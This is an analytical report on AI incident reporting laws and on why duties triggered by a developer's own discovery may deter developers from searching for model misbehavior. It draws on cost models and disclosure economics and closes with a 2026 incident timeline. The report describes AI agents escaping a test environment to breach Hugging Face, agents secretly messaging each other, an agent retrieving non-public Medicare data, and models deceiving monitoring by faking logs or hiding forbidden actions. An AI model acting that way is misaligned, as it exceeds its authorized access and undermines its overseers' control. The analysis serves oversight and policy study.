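# Reporting duties and AI developers' incentives not to investigate model misbehavior

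## Reporting duties that begin with a developer's own discovery

An incident reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell an authority about a defined kind of event within a set time. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have had such duties for decades. The authority can step in while an event is still going on, and over the years it can compare reports from many companies and notice patterns that no one company would have seen. Since 2025 several legislatures have put such duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's legislators explained in the findings that open their statute, SB 53, that authorities should hear promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" so that government can respond if threatening capabilities emerge in a model (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025, an archived copy of the enacted text).

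Model misbehavior, meaning conduct by a model that its developer did not intend or permit, may leave only a log file on the developer's own servers, whereas an air accident leaves wreckage and witnesses. Developers train and test a model for weeks or months before the public can use it, and they use unreleased models internally to write code and run experiments. The evidence from that period consists of test results, transcripts of what the model wrote and did, and alerts from software that scans the transcripts. The only outsiders who see any of it are the few evaluators whom a developer lets in. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself disclosed six more cases of misaligned behavior by its models in September 2026.

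Outsiders can fail to recognize a model's conduct even when it reaches them. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model under test submitted one visa application through the US State Department's public web form in May 2026 and nineteen more in August. Anthropic discovered this and other incidents in late September. On October 8 it told the department, which already had the forms, that a model had submitted them.

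### The state laws

SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must report every "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute lists four kinds:

1. death or bodily injury that follows when somebody, without authorization, gets into a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), changes them or copies them out;
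2. actual harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
3. a loss of control over a model that kills or injures somebody;
4. deception by a model, which "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place, outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

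Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic if it is material, if a developer could foresee it, and if it is the risk of a single incident in which a model plays a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in doing more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

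The developer has 15 days from "discovering" the incident to report it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report is short and gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident arose from the company's internal use of the model. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the public will get only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027. The state attorney general can seek fines for failing to report only from large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller companies that cross the computing threshold must still report, but they don't face these fines. The codified reporting section that Counsel Stack reproduced in May 2026 still had the enacted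 wording.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy the four categories almost word for word but shorten the deadline to 72 hours, keeping the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. They also describe the start of the deadline differently. In the official text of New York's reporting section, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The bill that the Illinois Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses only the reasonable-belief test.

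New York's 2026 amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what they had been, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The definitions and new maximums are in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which also moved the start of the law to January 1, 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A few provisions, including the independent audits, start later. As of December 2026, California's is the only one of the three reporting duties in effect.

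All three laws let a developer satisfy the state reporting duty by meeting the reporting standards in federal rules or guidance instead, if those standards are at least as strict and the state has designated them. New York still requires the developer to send it copies of the reports.

### The European and federal duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" (its term for the most capable ones) to keep track of, document and report serious incidents. Under Article 55, they must report without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the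 environment. The duty has applied since August 2025. The reporting sections of the three state laws do not require developers to keep track of or document incidents.

The United States has no federal statute of this kind. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found in September that a company which discovers alarming behavior in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly, unless the behavior also involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under an industry-specific rule. They describe federal law fairly, but their account of California covers the disclosure of risk assessments and omits the duty to report incidents. That duty can apply to some behavior that has hurt nobody, though the reports go to the state confidentially. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three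 serious frontier AI bills pending in Congress in early December.

At the federal level, developers have an instruction to report incidents. On October 9, 2026, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, issued a statement to all frontier developers. They wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, and that the process "is not optional". Curi and colleagues, who printed the statement in full, noted that it did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to comply. The statement also doesn't define an incident or specify whether "immediately" counts from the event or from the developer's discovery of it. For the May visa application, those two dates are more than four months apart.

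Later events in October did little to clarify the instruction's legal force. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on October 15, according to a White House account reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It did assign Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, to build a system for developers to report through. The statement refers to a memorandum of understanding between the government and the developers, and President Trump has called the accord that AI executives signed in September "morally binding". A day after the meeting, three federal agencies published incident practices, which *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes as voluntary. The instruction therefore looks like a political demand based on a pledge. A developer would be unwise to ignore it, but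 it is hard to say which law that would break.

| Duty | Deadline | Deadline runs from | Highest fine for not reporting | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | discovering the incident | $1 million per violation | in force |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million | starts January 1, 2027 |
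| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | learning facts that support a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million | starts January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "without undue delay" | not specified in the article | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | applies since August 2025 |
| White House instruction | "immediately" | not specified | none named | issued October 9, 2026 |

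### Discovery triggers and harm triggers

The trigger of a legal reporting duty is the event that starts it. A harm trigger is an injury, damage or some other event that people outside the company can observe. A discovery trigger is a finding by the developer itself, so the duty does not arise until the developer makes that finding.

Three of the four state categories apply only when someone dies or is injured, or when a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm. The EU's duty is similar because its definition depends on what an incident led to, although a breach of fundamental rights may be harder for outsiders to spot than a death or a power failure. The fourth state category, deception, applies even if no one is harmed. The model only has to deceive the developer, and the proof is in the developer's own logs and tests.

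In every category, including those that require an injury, the state deadlines run from what the developer discovers or learns. A company might be slow to find out that its model contributed to a death, but relatives, doctors, police or perhaps reporters can bring it the facts, and the deadline then runs whether or not the company went looking. California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents directly to the state. That channel is of little use when a model disables its monitoring on an internal server, because the public has no way of knowing about it.

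California's bill once covered more incidents that caused no harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, lists the changes that the bill's backers had accepted to meet opposition. One limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", and another lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Because of the narrower categories, only the deception category could apply if a model copied its own weights to an outside computer and nobody was hurt. The categories for weights and loss of control both require death or injury. The deception category is the only part of the definition that can give the early warning the legislature wanted, but it depends on the developer having looked for deception.

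This detail is easy to miss, and the same committee analysis misstates it in its synopsis, which puts the deadline at 15 days from "the incident". The bill, and the analysis's summary of it a few pages later, put the deadline at 15 days from discovering the incident. If the synopsis were right, a developer that discovered a deception six months after it happened would already be in breach. Under the bill, that developer still has 15 days to report, and one that never discovers the deception has no duty to report it.

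New York and Illinois close part of this gap. The deadline there applies once a developer has learned facts that support a reasonable belief, even if it declines to draw the conclusion. None of the three reporting sections goes further by adopting a rule of constructive knowledge, under which the law treats a company as knowing whatever reasonable care would have revealed. Securities law also depends on the company's own judgment. Merken and Scarcella explain that a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if it determines that the incident is material to investors.

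### Ways of avoiding a discovery trigger

When a reporting duty begins with a developer's discovery of model misbehavior, the developer can avoid triggering it by not looking for misbehavior, not recording what it finds, or classifying it as something else. The examples below are invented.

Not looking means leaving undone the test, search or review that would produce the finding. A company runs a coding agent on its internal servers and stores all the logs. An engineer proposes a scan of the past year's logs for cases in which the agent switched off its own monitoring. The scan would take two people a month, and a manager turns it down. If the logs contain such a case, nobody at the company learns the facts, and the deadline never starts in any of the three states. The manager may have been thinking only of the two people and the month. The reporting duty comes out the same whatever the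 motive was, and the reporting sections themselves do not order a search. (SB 53 does require large developers to publish a framework that describes how they approach identifying critical safety incidents, and to comply with it.)

Not recording means that someone sees the misbehavior but the company keeps no usable trace of it. Suppose a researcher reads a transcript in which a model faked a log entry to get past an automated check. She mentions it to her supervisor on a call, they agree not to open a ticket, and the company deletes the transcript a month later on its ordinary schedule. The duty to report may well have arisen, because two employees knew the facts, but the company has avoided leaving evidence. An attorney general who wanted to show that the company had discovered an incident, and on what day, would have to rely on the two employees' memories.

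Relabeling means describing or classifying a finding so that it falls outside the definition of what the company must report. Suppose a model hides a forbidden action from its monitoring software during routine internal work. The team writes this up fully but files it as a "tool-use error", a heading that the company's lawyers do not review for reportable incidents. The company can produce the record on request, but it sends no report to the state. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The law's deception category also gives the developer an easier way to relabel than inventing a heading. The category depends on whether an evaluation was "designed to elicit" the behavior and whether the risk rose "materially", and the developer makes the initial judgment on both.

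## Calculating when it pays a developer not to look

A frontier developer whose reporting duty begins when it discovers misbehavior itself must decide whether to search for misbehavior and, if it finds any, whether to report it. A company that expects reporting to be expensive can take that into account when deciding whether to search. A short calculation shows when that expectation is enough to stop the search. The numbers are invented and set close to the break-even point so that the effects of rule changes are easy to see.

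| Quantity | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the search | k | $1m |
| Chance that the search finds reportable misbehavior | q | 10% |
| Cost of fixing the misbehavior | F | $5m |
| Developer's own loss if unfixed misbehavior does harm | L | $400m |
| Chance of that loss, which the fix removes | d | 5% |
| Cost to the developer of reporting a finding | R | $10m |
| Developer's loss if someone exposes a concealed finding | P | $80m |
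| Chance that someone exposes it | e | 5% or 30% |

It is easiest to start from the end. Suppose the search has found something. The fix costs $5m and removes a 5% chance of losing $400m, which is worth $20m on average. Before any thought of reporting, the finding is therefore worth $15m to the developer:

B = d × L − F = 0.05 × $400m − $5m = $15m

The developer then compares the cost of reporting, R, with the average cost of concealment, e × P, and picks the cheaper. Call that amount c:

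c = the smaller of R and e × P

Before the search, the developer has a chance q of gaining B minus c, and it pays k whatever happens. The value of searching, compared with not searching, is:

V = q × (B − c) − k

With no duty to report, c is zero and V is 0.1 × $15m − $1m = +$0.5m, so the developer looks for its own benefit. Now suppose a law requires the developer to report each finding, at a cost of $10m, and the developer always obeys. V falls to 0.1 × ($15m − $10m) − $1m = −$0.5m, so the developer stops looking. The state receives no report, and nobody fixes the misbehavior that the search would have had a one-in-ten chance of finding.

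A less obedient developer considers concealing what it finds. If exposure would cost it $80m and has a 5% chance of happening, concealment costs $4m on average, which is less than the report. The developer searches, fixes what it finds and keeps quiet, and V is +$0.1m. If tougher enforcement raises the chance of exposure to 30%, concealment costs $24m on average. The developer would then report anything it found instead of concealing it, so V falls back to −$0.5m and it doesn't search.

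A safe harbor rule, which reduces penalties or liability for companies that report, changes both decisions. If the rule cuts the cost of reporting to $2m, reporting is cheaper than concealment at either rate of exposure, and V is +$0.3m.

In the last case, the law imposes $10m in reporting and investigation costs only after misbehavior has injured somebody, whether or not the developer knew of it beforehand. Finding the misbehavior then adds no cost by itself, and fixing it removes a 5% chance of losing $410m rather than $400m. V is +$0.55m, slightly more than with no duty. The drawback is that the state learns only of misbehavior that has already injured somebody.

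| Rule | Cost attached to a finding | Value of searching | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | none | +$0.5m | searches and fixes |
| Duty, always obeyed | $10m | −$0.5m | does not search |
| Duty, 5% exposure | $4m | +$0.1m | searches, fixes and conceals |
| Duty, 30% exposure | $10m | −$0.5m | does not search |
| Duty with safe harbor | $2m | +$0.3m | searches, fixes and reports |
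| $10m cost after harm only | none | +$0.55m | searches and fixes |

### Which numbers decide the result

If a search costs $1m and succeeds one time in ten, each finding costs $10m on average. Each finding is worth $15m, which leaves $5m to cover the legal costs that follow from it. The developer searches if either the cost of reporting or the average cost of concealment is below $5m, and doesn't search if both are above it.

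The effect of enforcement is less simple than the table suggests. With an $80m penalty and a $10m reporting cost, searching stops paying once the chance of exposure passes 6.25%, where concealment costs $5m on average. The developer starts to prefer reporting only at 12.5%, where concealment costs $10m. Between those two levels, it would neither search nor report a problem it found by chance. Above 12.5%, it still wouldn't search, but it would report chance findings. If reporting costs $2m instead, the developer searches whatever the chance of exposure, and reports what it finds once that chance reaches 2.5%.

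The remaining quantities determine how many searches a duty could deter. The next table changes one number at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Quantity changed | Search pays with no duty if it is | Search pays with a $10m report if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the search | below $1.5m | below $0.5m |
| Chance of a finding | above 6.7% | above 20% |
| Developer's own loss | above $300m | above $500m |
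| Chance of loss that the fix removes | above 3.75% | above 6.25% |
| Cost of the fix | below $10m | never (a free fix only breaks even) |

Only the cases between the two columns matter for the design of a reporting duty, because a developer that stands to lose $600m searches under either rule, while one that stands to lose $200m doesn't search under either. The duty mostly doesn't deter cheap searches. If the scan of old logs that the manager turned down would have cost $100,000 and had a 10% chance of a finding, it would have been worth $400,000 even with each report costing $10m. With a 1% chance, it would have been worth $50,000 without the duty and −$50,000 with it. The duty is therefore most likely to deter searches that are expensive or unlikely to find anything, and a search for a rare kind of deception may well be both.

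R and P, the two numbers that a legislator can influence most directly, are also hard to estimate. A lawyer might prepare California's short report in a few days. Most of a $10m reporting cost would have to come afterwards, from questions from officials, a delayed release, a leak, or a plaintiff's lawyer obtaining the document. A developer that expects none of these has an R far below $5m, so the duty gives it no reason to stop looking.

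The $80m penalty is much larger than the state fines, which in California stop at $1m. If a developer risked only a single $1m fine, concealment would be cheaper than a report that cost $10m, even if it were certain to be exposed. The rest of the $80m would have to come from lost customers, lawsuits or angry officials. The European maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover reaches $80m for a company with a turnover of about $2.7 billion.

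Some of the calculation's assumptions overstate how much a duty deters searching, and others understate it. The calculation assumes that a developer that never searches never has to report. In practice, harm can reveal the misbehavior, and the developer must then report it. Counting that later $10m cost raises the value of searching under the duty by only $0.05m, from −$0.5m to −$0.45m. The calculation also assumes that a search finds any misbehavior present and raises no false alarms. Real transcripts are ambiguous, and the hours lawyers spend on each doubtful one add to the cost of searching.

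The example also assumes that the developer weighs only average gains and losses. A company that gives extra weight to ruinous losses will search more than the formula predicts, though it will also fear exposure more. The example further assumes that a developer can fix misbehavior it is concealing without giving itself away. Retraining a model or postponing a release leaves traces that employees can see, so a fix may raise the chance of exposure. Leaving the finding out of the records, or filing it under a harmless heading, lowers that chance.

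### Economic theory of testing and disclosure

Economists first studied this problem in markets where sellers know more about their products than buyers do. Their starting point is a result called unraveling, which *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, traces to two papers from 1981. Suppose that every seller knows the quality of its own product, that buyers know this, and that proof costs nothing. The best seller discloses to stand out, then the second best does the same, and so on until only the worst is silent. Sellers therefore disclose without a law requiring it. The argument fails if a silent seller might not know its product's quality.

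Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, model sellers who can choose whether to test their products. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the result, so the seller does better to test and publish. If the law requires sellers to publish every result and they obey it, silence can only mean that a seller hasn't tested, so it can skip the test without arousing suspicion. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings. They present the result as one about costly testing, but in Matthews and Postlewaite's analysis sellers decline to test even though testing is free.

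*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn the risk of their own products, with testing costs that differ between firms. How much a firm would pay depends on the disclosure rule, as an invented example shows, using the form that profit takes in the paper's linear case. The firm's profit is (10 − h)², where h is the harm that buyers expect from the product. The true harm is 0 or 4 with equal chances, and no firm knows which until it tests.

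Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns 100 or 36, which averages 68. A firm that doesn't test earns 64 because buyers assume the average harm of 2, so the test is worth 4.

Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that finds a harm of 4 keeps quiet. If two-thirds of firms test, half of the silent firms have found a harm of 4 and the other half never tested. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they assume a harm of 3, and every silent firm earns 49. A firm that tests earns 100 if the news is good and 49 if it is bad, an average of 74.5. A firm that doesn't test earns 49, so the test is now worth 25.5.

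The duty lowers the value of the test from 25.5 to 4 because the firm can no longer hide bad news and buyers no longer treat its ignorance as a bad sign. Polinsky and Shavell prove that mandatory disclosure always lowers the value of testing, but never to zero. Either rule can be better for the public, because mandatory disclosure lets buyers make better use of existing information, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to gather more. In the invented example the information is worth 8 to society, so firms have too little reason to test under the duty and too much without it.

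More testing is therefore not always better, at least where its main effect is to move money between sellers and buyers. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives too much incentive to acquire information, and that it is desirable to require sellers to disclose. A later analysis, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, limits that conclusion. If owners know more than buyers even before they investigate, mandatory disclosure is no longer best, and voluntary disclosure may be better in some conditions. A developer is in a similar position, since it trained the model and has some idea where problems might be.

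These results apply only in part to the state laws. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, buyers respond to good news as well as bad, and a firm can set its price accordingly, so knowledge is always of some use. The state laws require reports only of bad news, and the reports stay confidential. A developer therefore cannot win customers by having nothing to report, and customers cannot tell which developers have kept silent. The suspicion that pushes sellers to test under voluntary disclosure thus puts little pressure on developers, and a finding can leave a developer worse off than if it had not looked. If reporting cost $20m in the earlier example, a developer that obeys the law would turn down a search even if it were free.

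Even people who know that somebody is silent can have too little suspicion. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* summarizes laboratory experiments by the economists Jin, Luca and Martin in which people disclosed private information when it was favorable and withheld it when it was not. As the headline indicates, the people who were not given the information may not be suspicious enough. An agency that receives no reports from a large developer for a year might make the same mistake.

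A regulator's power to withdraw a product gives its developer another reason to stop testing. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) analyzes this incentive for companies that can test for free. The company and the regulator both want to keep a safe product and withdraw an unsafe one, but the regulator requires more confidence that the product is safe. For example, confidence might start at 80%, with the regulator withdrawing the product below 70% and the company doing so only below 30%. Tests sometimes settle whether the product is safe, but when they don't, confidence slowly falls.

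If the regulator sees every test, the company stops as soon as confidence has fallen to 70%, because one more indecisive result would make it lose a product that it still thinks is good enough. If the company tests in private, it keeps testing and discloses any clear proof of danger, since it doesn't want an unsafe product either. Both sides can then be better off than with full transparency, but only if the regulator starts out in favor of the product and the two sides' standards are far apart. When the standards are close, the company tests just as much in the open, and the regulator does better to see everything. If the company wants to keep the product whether or not it is safe, and the regulator starts out in favor, the company doesn't test under either rule.

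Herresthal also considers a regulator that sees the private results only some of the time. In the cases where secrecy helps, the regulator does best when its chance of seeing them is above zero but low enough that the company keeps testing. The exposure rate in the developer's calculation has a similar limit. The developer kept searching at a rate of 5% and stopped at 30%, though the state gained no report at the lower rate.

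### The developer's own need for the information

One reasonable objection is that developers have to study their models anyway. A coding agent that deceives its user or switches off a safeguard is a defective product, and a company has to find a defect before it can repair it. Engineers read transcripts to find out why a task failed, and the same transcripts reveal misbehavior, so the extra cost of the search is close to zero. In the example, a free search is worth +$0.5m even when findings must be reported, because a finding is worth $15m to the developer and costs $10m to report.

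The objection has support in the theory. Polinsky and Shavell find that the disclosure rule doesn't affect testing under strict liability, where a company pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Buyers know they will be compensated, so they don't mind the risk, and the company gains nothing by hiding it. The company still wants the information because it needs to know its costs to set a price. This result depends on full compensation and on reporting itself not hurting the company. A developer that fears the consequences of the report itself meets neither condition.

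A developer's own reason to search therefore depends on how much of the harm it bears. In the example, the developer itself loses $400m. Suppose instead that misbehavior would do $400m of damage in total, but half would fall on third parties who could never recover their losses. The developer would then lose $200m, a finding would be worth $5m to it, and the search would be worth −$0.5m even without a reporting duty. Neither abolishing the duty nor creating a perfect safe harbor would lead the developer to search. Making it liable for the third parties' losses might, and so might a legal requirement to search.

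The information that developers need for their products also differs from the information that the laws require. A company will look hard for behavior that annoys customers. It has less commercial reason to find out whether a model that does its tasks well also deceives the company's monitoring in a way that has not yet caused any losses. Some developers may care a great deal about this, out of conviction or fear of losing control of a model. Their own loss then includes more than money, and the calculation predicts that they will keep looking. The objection is therefore strongest for ordinary debugging and for developers who care about such deception, and weakest for an expensive search that would produce only evidence of a danger to other people.

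### Self-reporting and internal policing

Other research studies what makes a wrongdoer report a violation they already know about. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), a person who has done something harmful can confess and pay a sanction r, or stay silent and face a larger sanction s with probability p. The person confesses if r is no more than p × s, the expected sanction for staying silent. If an authority sets r equal to p × s, everyone who did the act confesses, and the act is deterred as much as before because the expected sanction hasn't changed. The authority also saves money because it no longer has to investigate the people who confess.

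The developer's choice between reporting and concealing follows the same rule, with R in place of r and e × P in place of p × s. But the people in Kaplow and Shavell's analysis already know what they have done, whereas a developer has to search first. With a 30% chance of exposure and an $80m penalty, the developer will report known misbehavior if the report costs no more than $24m, but it will search for unknown misbehavior only if the report would cost less than $5m. If a legislator set the cost of reporting by Kaplow and Shavell's rule alone, developers might report the misbehavior they knew about but stop searching for more.

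Even the prediction that more exposure brings more reports depends on the setting. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, an analysis of sellers who owe damages if they hide an estimate of an asset's value, found that sellers disclose less often when the damages or the chance of getting caught go up. A plausible reason is that buyers will pay more for an asset when they can expect damages if the seller has hidden something. No one pays a developer more for a missing incident report, so the prediction probably holds for the state duties, but it may fail where customers' contracts compensate them for undisclosed incidents.

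The closest legal parallel to the decision to search is a problem in American criminal law that Arlen identified in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Under that law, a company is liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it tried to prevent them. Internal policing deters employees, but it also exposes crimes for which the company can then be punished. *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Arlen, 2012) explains that companies will not police themselves unless doing so lowers their expected sanction, which is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

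This effect can stop a search even when no law requires a report. Suppose that a developer would owe $20m if a court learned of the misbehavior. A search creates records, which raises the chance of that from 5% to 30%. Expected liability then rises from $1m to $6m, and the extra $5m uses up everything left to cover the cost of a finding. The law would have to reduce the $20m to about $3.3m for companies that searched to keep their expected liability unchanged, so a discount of a quarter or a half would not be enough.

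Arlen makes this criticism of the federal sentencing guidelines for companies, which have offered reduced fines since 1991 to those that police themselves and report. The reductions are too small where policing greatly raises the chance of a sanction, and they are smallest for large companies whose managers took part in the crime. (Crimes at listed companies also lasted as long after the guidelines came in as before, which fits the argument without proving it.)

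Arlen's condition is somewhat too strict for model misbehavior. An employee's crime may make money for the company, in which case the company has little reason of its own to uncover it. Misbehavior by a model more often threatens the developer's own product, and in the example the developer will accept up to $5m in extra expected cost per finding before it stops searching. On the other hand, part of the benefit of policing employees is that they behave better when they expect to get caught. A developer can't count on the same response from a model, so almost all the benefit has to come from fixing the misbehavior it finds.

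*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares ways of holding companies liable. Strict liability, under which a company pays for every wrong, gives it the right incentives to limit dangerous activities and make wrongdoing difficult. It works badly for monitoring, investigating and reporting, because a company that does these things well makes its own punishment more likely. Liability that depends on whether the company carried out those duties gives it better incentives to do so. For most cases, the paper favors a combination of the two: penalties are high, companies that monitor and report get a large reduction, and even a company that has done everything right pays something for the harm. The state laws have no comparable charge for the harm itself, and their fines for failing to report punish only that failure.

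*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) considers how fines affect whether a company looks for its own violations of pollution rules and whether it corrects them. A regulator wants the company to do both, but a fine that encourages one can discourage the other. The paper's solution is to make the fine depend on how hard the company investigated, so that a company that searched thoroughly and still missed something would pay less than one that never looked. But a regulator often can't observe that effort and must rely on signs of it, such as whether the company disclosed the violation itself. Disclosure is a poor sign of effort if the company found the problem by accident, and a thorough search that finds no violations leaves nothing to disclose.

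### Experiments on chosen ignorance

All of these theories assume that people avoid information because it would cost them money. Experiments show that many avoid it even when it is free and carries no penalty. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked participants to choose between $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each of them. When participants could see all the amounts, 74% chose the equal split.

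In another version, participants saw only their own payments, which were still $6 and $5. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped between the two options, in which case A was better for both people. Participants could click a button to find out which, for free. Of the 32 who made this choice, 44% did not click. When the stranger's payments were the original ones, only 38% of participants chose the equal division. Many people seem willing to give up a dollar to treat a stranger fairly when they know how their choice affects the stranger, but prefer not to find out.

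With so few participants, the exact percentages mean little, but later experiments found the same pattern. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined 22 studies with 6,531 participants. On average, 40% avoided easily available information about how their decision would affect someone else. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could stay ignorant than when the experimenters gave them the information. People who chose to find out were somewhat more generous than people who received the information without asking. These results suggest that some people use ignorance as an excuse, and that the people who care most are the ones who choose to find out.

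The 40% is not an estimate for AI companies, because the participants were individuals who decided alone, for small sums, and usually with no one to answer to afterwards. At a frontier developer, engineers, managers and lawyers all take part in the decision to search, and any of them may object or keep a copy of the proposal, which should make it harder to choose ignorance. Other differences make it easier. The participants could get the information by clicking a button, whereas a developer has to pay for it and can give the cost as a respectable reason to say no. Responsibility is also spread across a company, so no one person has to feel that they chose not to know.

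The experiments are most relevant to harm to other people. Participants knew exactly what they would earn and avoided only the facts about the stranger. A developer in the same position knows that its model sells but does not know what it might do to somebody else. The formula counts such harm at zero unless the developer expects to pay for it. The experiments suggest that a manager with a conscience would give the harm more weight if they knew about it, but that many managers would prefer not to find out. A safe harbor does not change that preference, because it lowers only the cost of reporting what the company has already found.

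## Judging from the record of 2026 whether developers avoid looking

Outsiders cannot see a frontier developer decide not to look for misbehavior, but a habit of such decisions would leave evidence. Victims and outside testers would often find incidents before the developer did. Incidents would go undiscovered for months because nobody was reading the logs. Companies would start looking only after a scandal at a competitor. A company that was willing to look but reluctant to tell would instead wait a long time after discovering an incident before informing the people affected.

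All of these traces can have innocent causes. A developer with billions of transcripts may take months to find the few that matter, even if it tries hard, and developers learn what to look for from a competitor's scandal. Judging whether a company avoided looking therefore depends on details such as what it already knew and how hard the search turned out to be.

### The incidents and their dates

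| Incident (2026) | When it happened | Who found it, and when | Who was told, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, by July 16; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 | public, July 16; OpenAI's role, July 21 |
| Claude models and three organizations | from April | Anthropic, July 24 | organizations, from July 27; public, July 30 |
| Claude model and a fourth organization | January | Anthropic, August | public, September |
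| Gemini and three companies | May | Google's outside tester notified developers in late July | public, September 18 |
| OpenAI agent and the Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | OpenAI, by August 12 | Australian agency, September 10; public, September 23 |
| Claude model and US visa applications | May and August | Anthropic, late September | State Department, October 8; public, October |
| Claude model and a false police tip | July | Anthropic, late September | Philadelphia police, early October; public, October |

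Hugging Face is a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16 it announced that it had contained a break-in to its systems by an AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The company had been testing how well the models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards turned off, and the models had left the test environment to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, dates the security alert that prompted the company's investigation to July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

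OpenAI had seen signs much earlier. According to its August account, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced it to the agents' improvised message board and decided that the test did not need to stop. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not understand that agents had been communicating or why it mattered. After they had the damaged system rebuilt, the tests resumed, and the agents were inside Hugging Face within days.

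OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach through a review that covered billions of past training and evaluation runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. On June 19 an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented this by August 12. On September 10 OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the message a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records or personal information.

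Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 23. He complained that OpenAI had taken nearly three months to reveal it (Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026). OpenAI apologized on September 29. It conceded that it should have done more to notify the government promptly after discovering the breach (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the company also admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. After the apology, Albanese said the company had been constructive and open since the breach came to light (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026).

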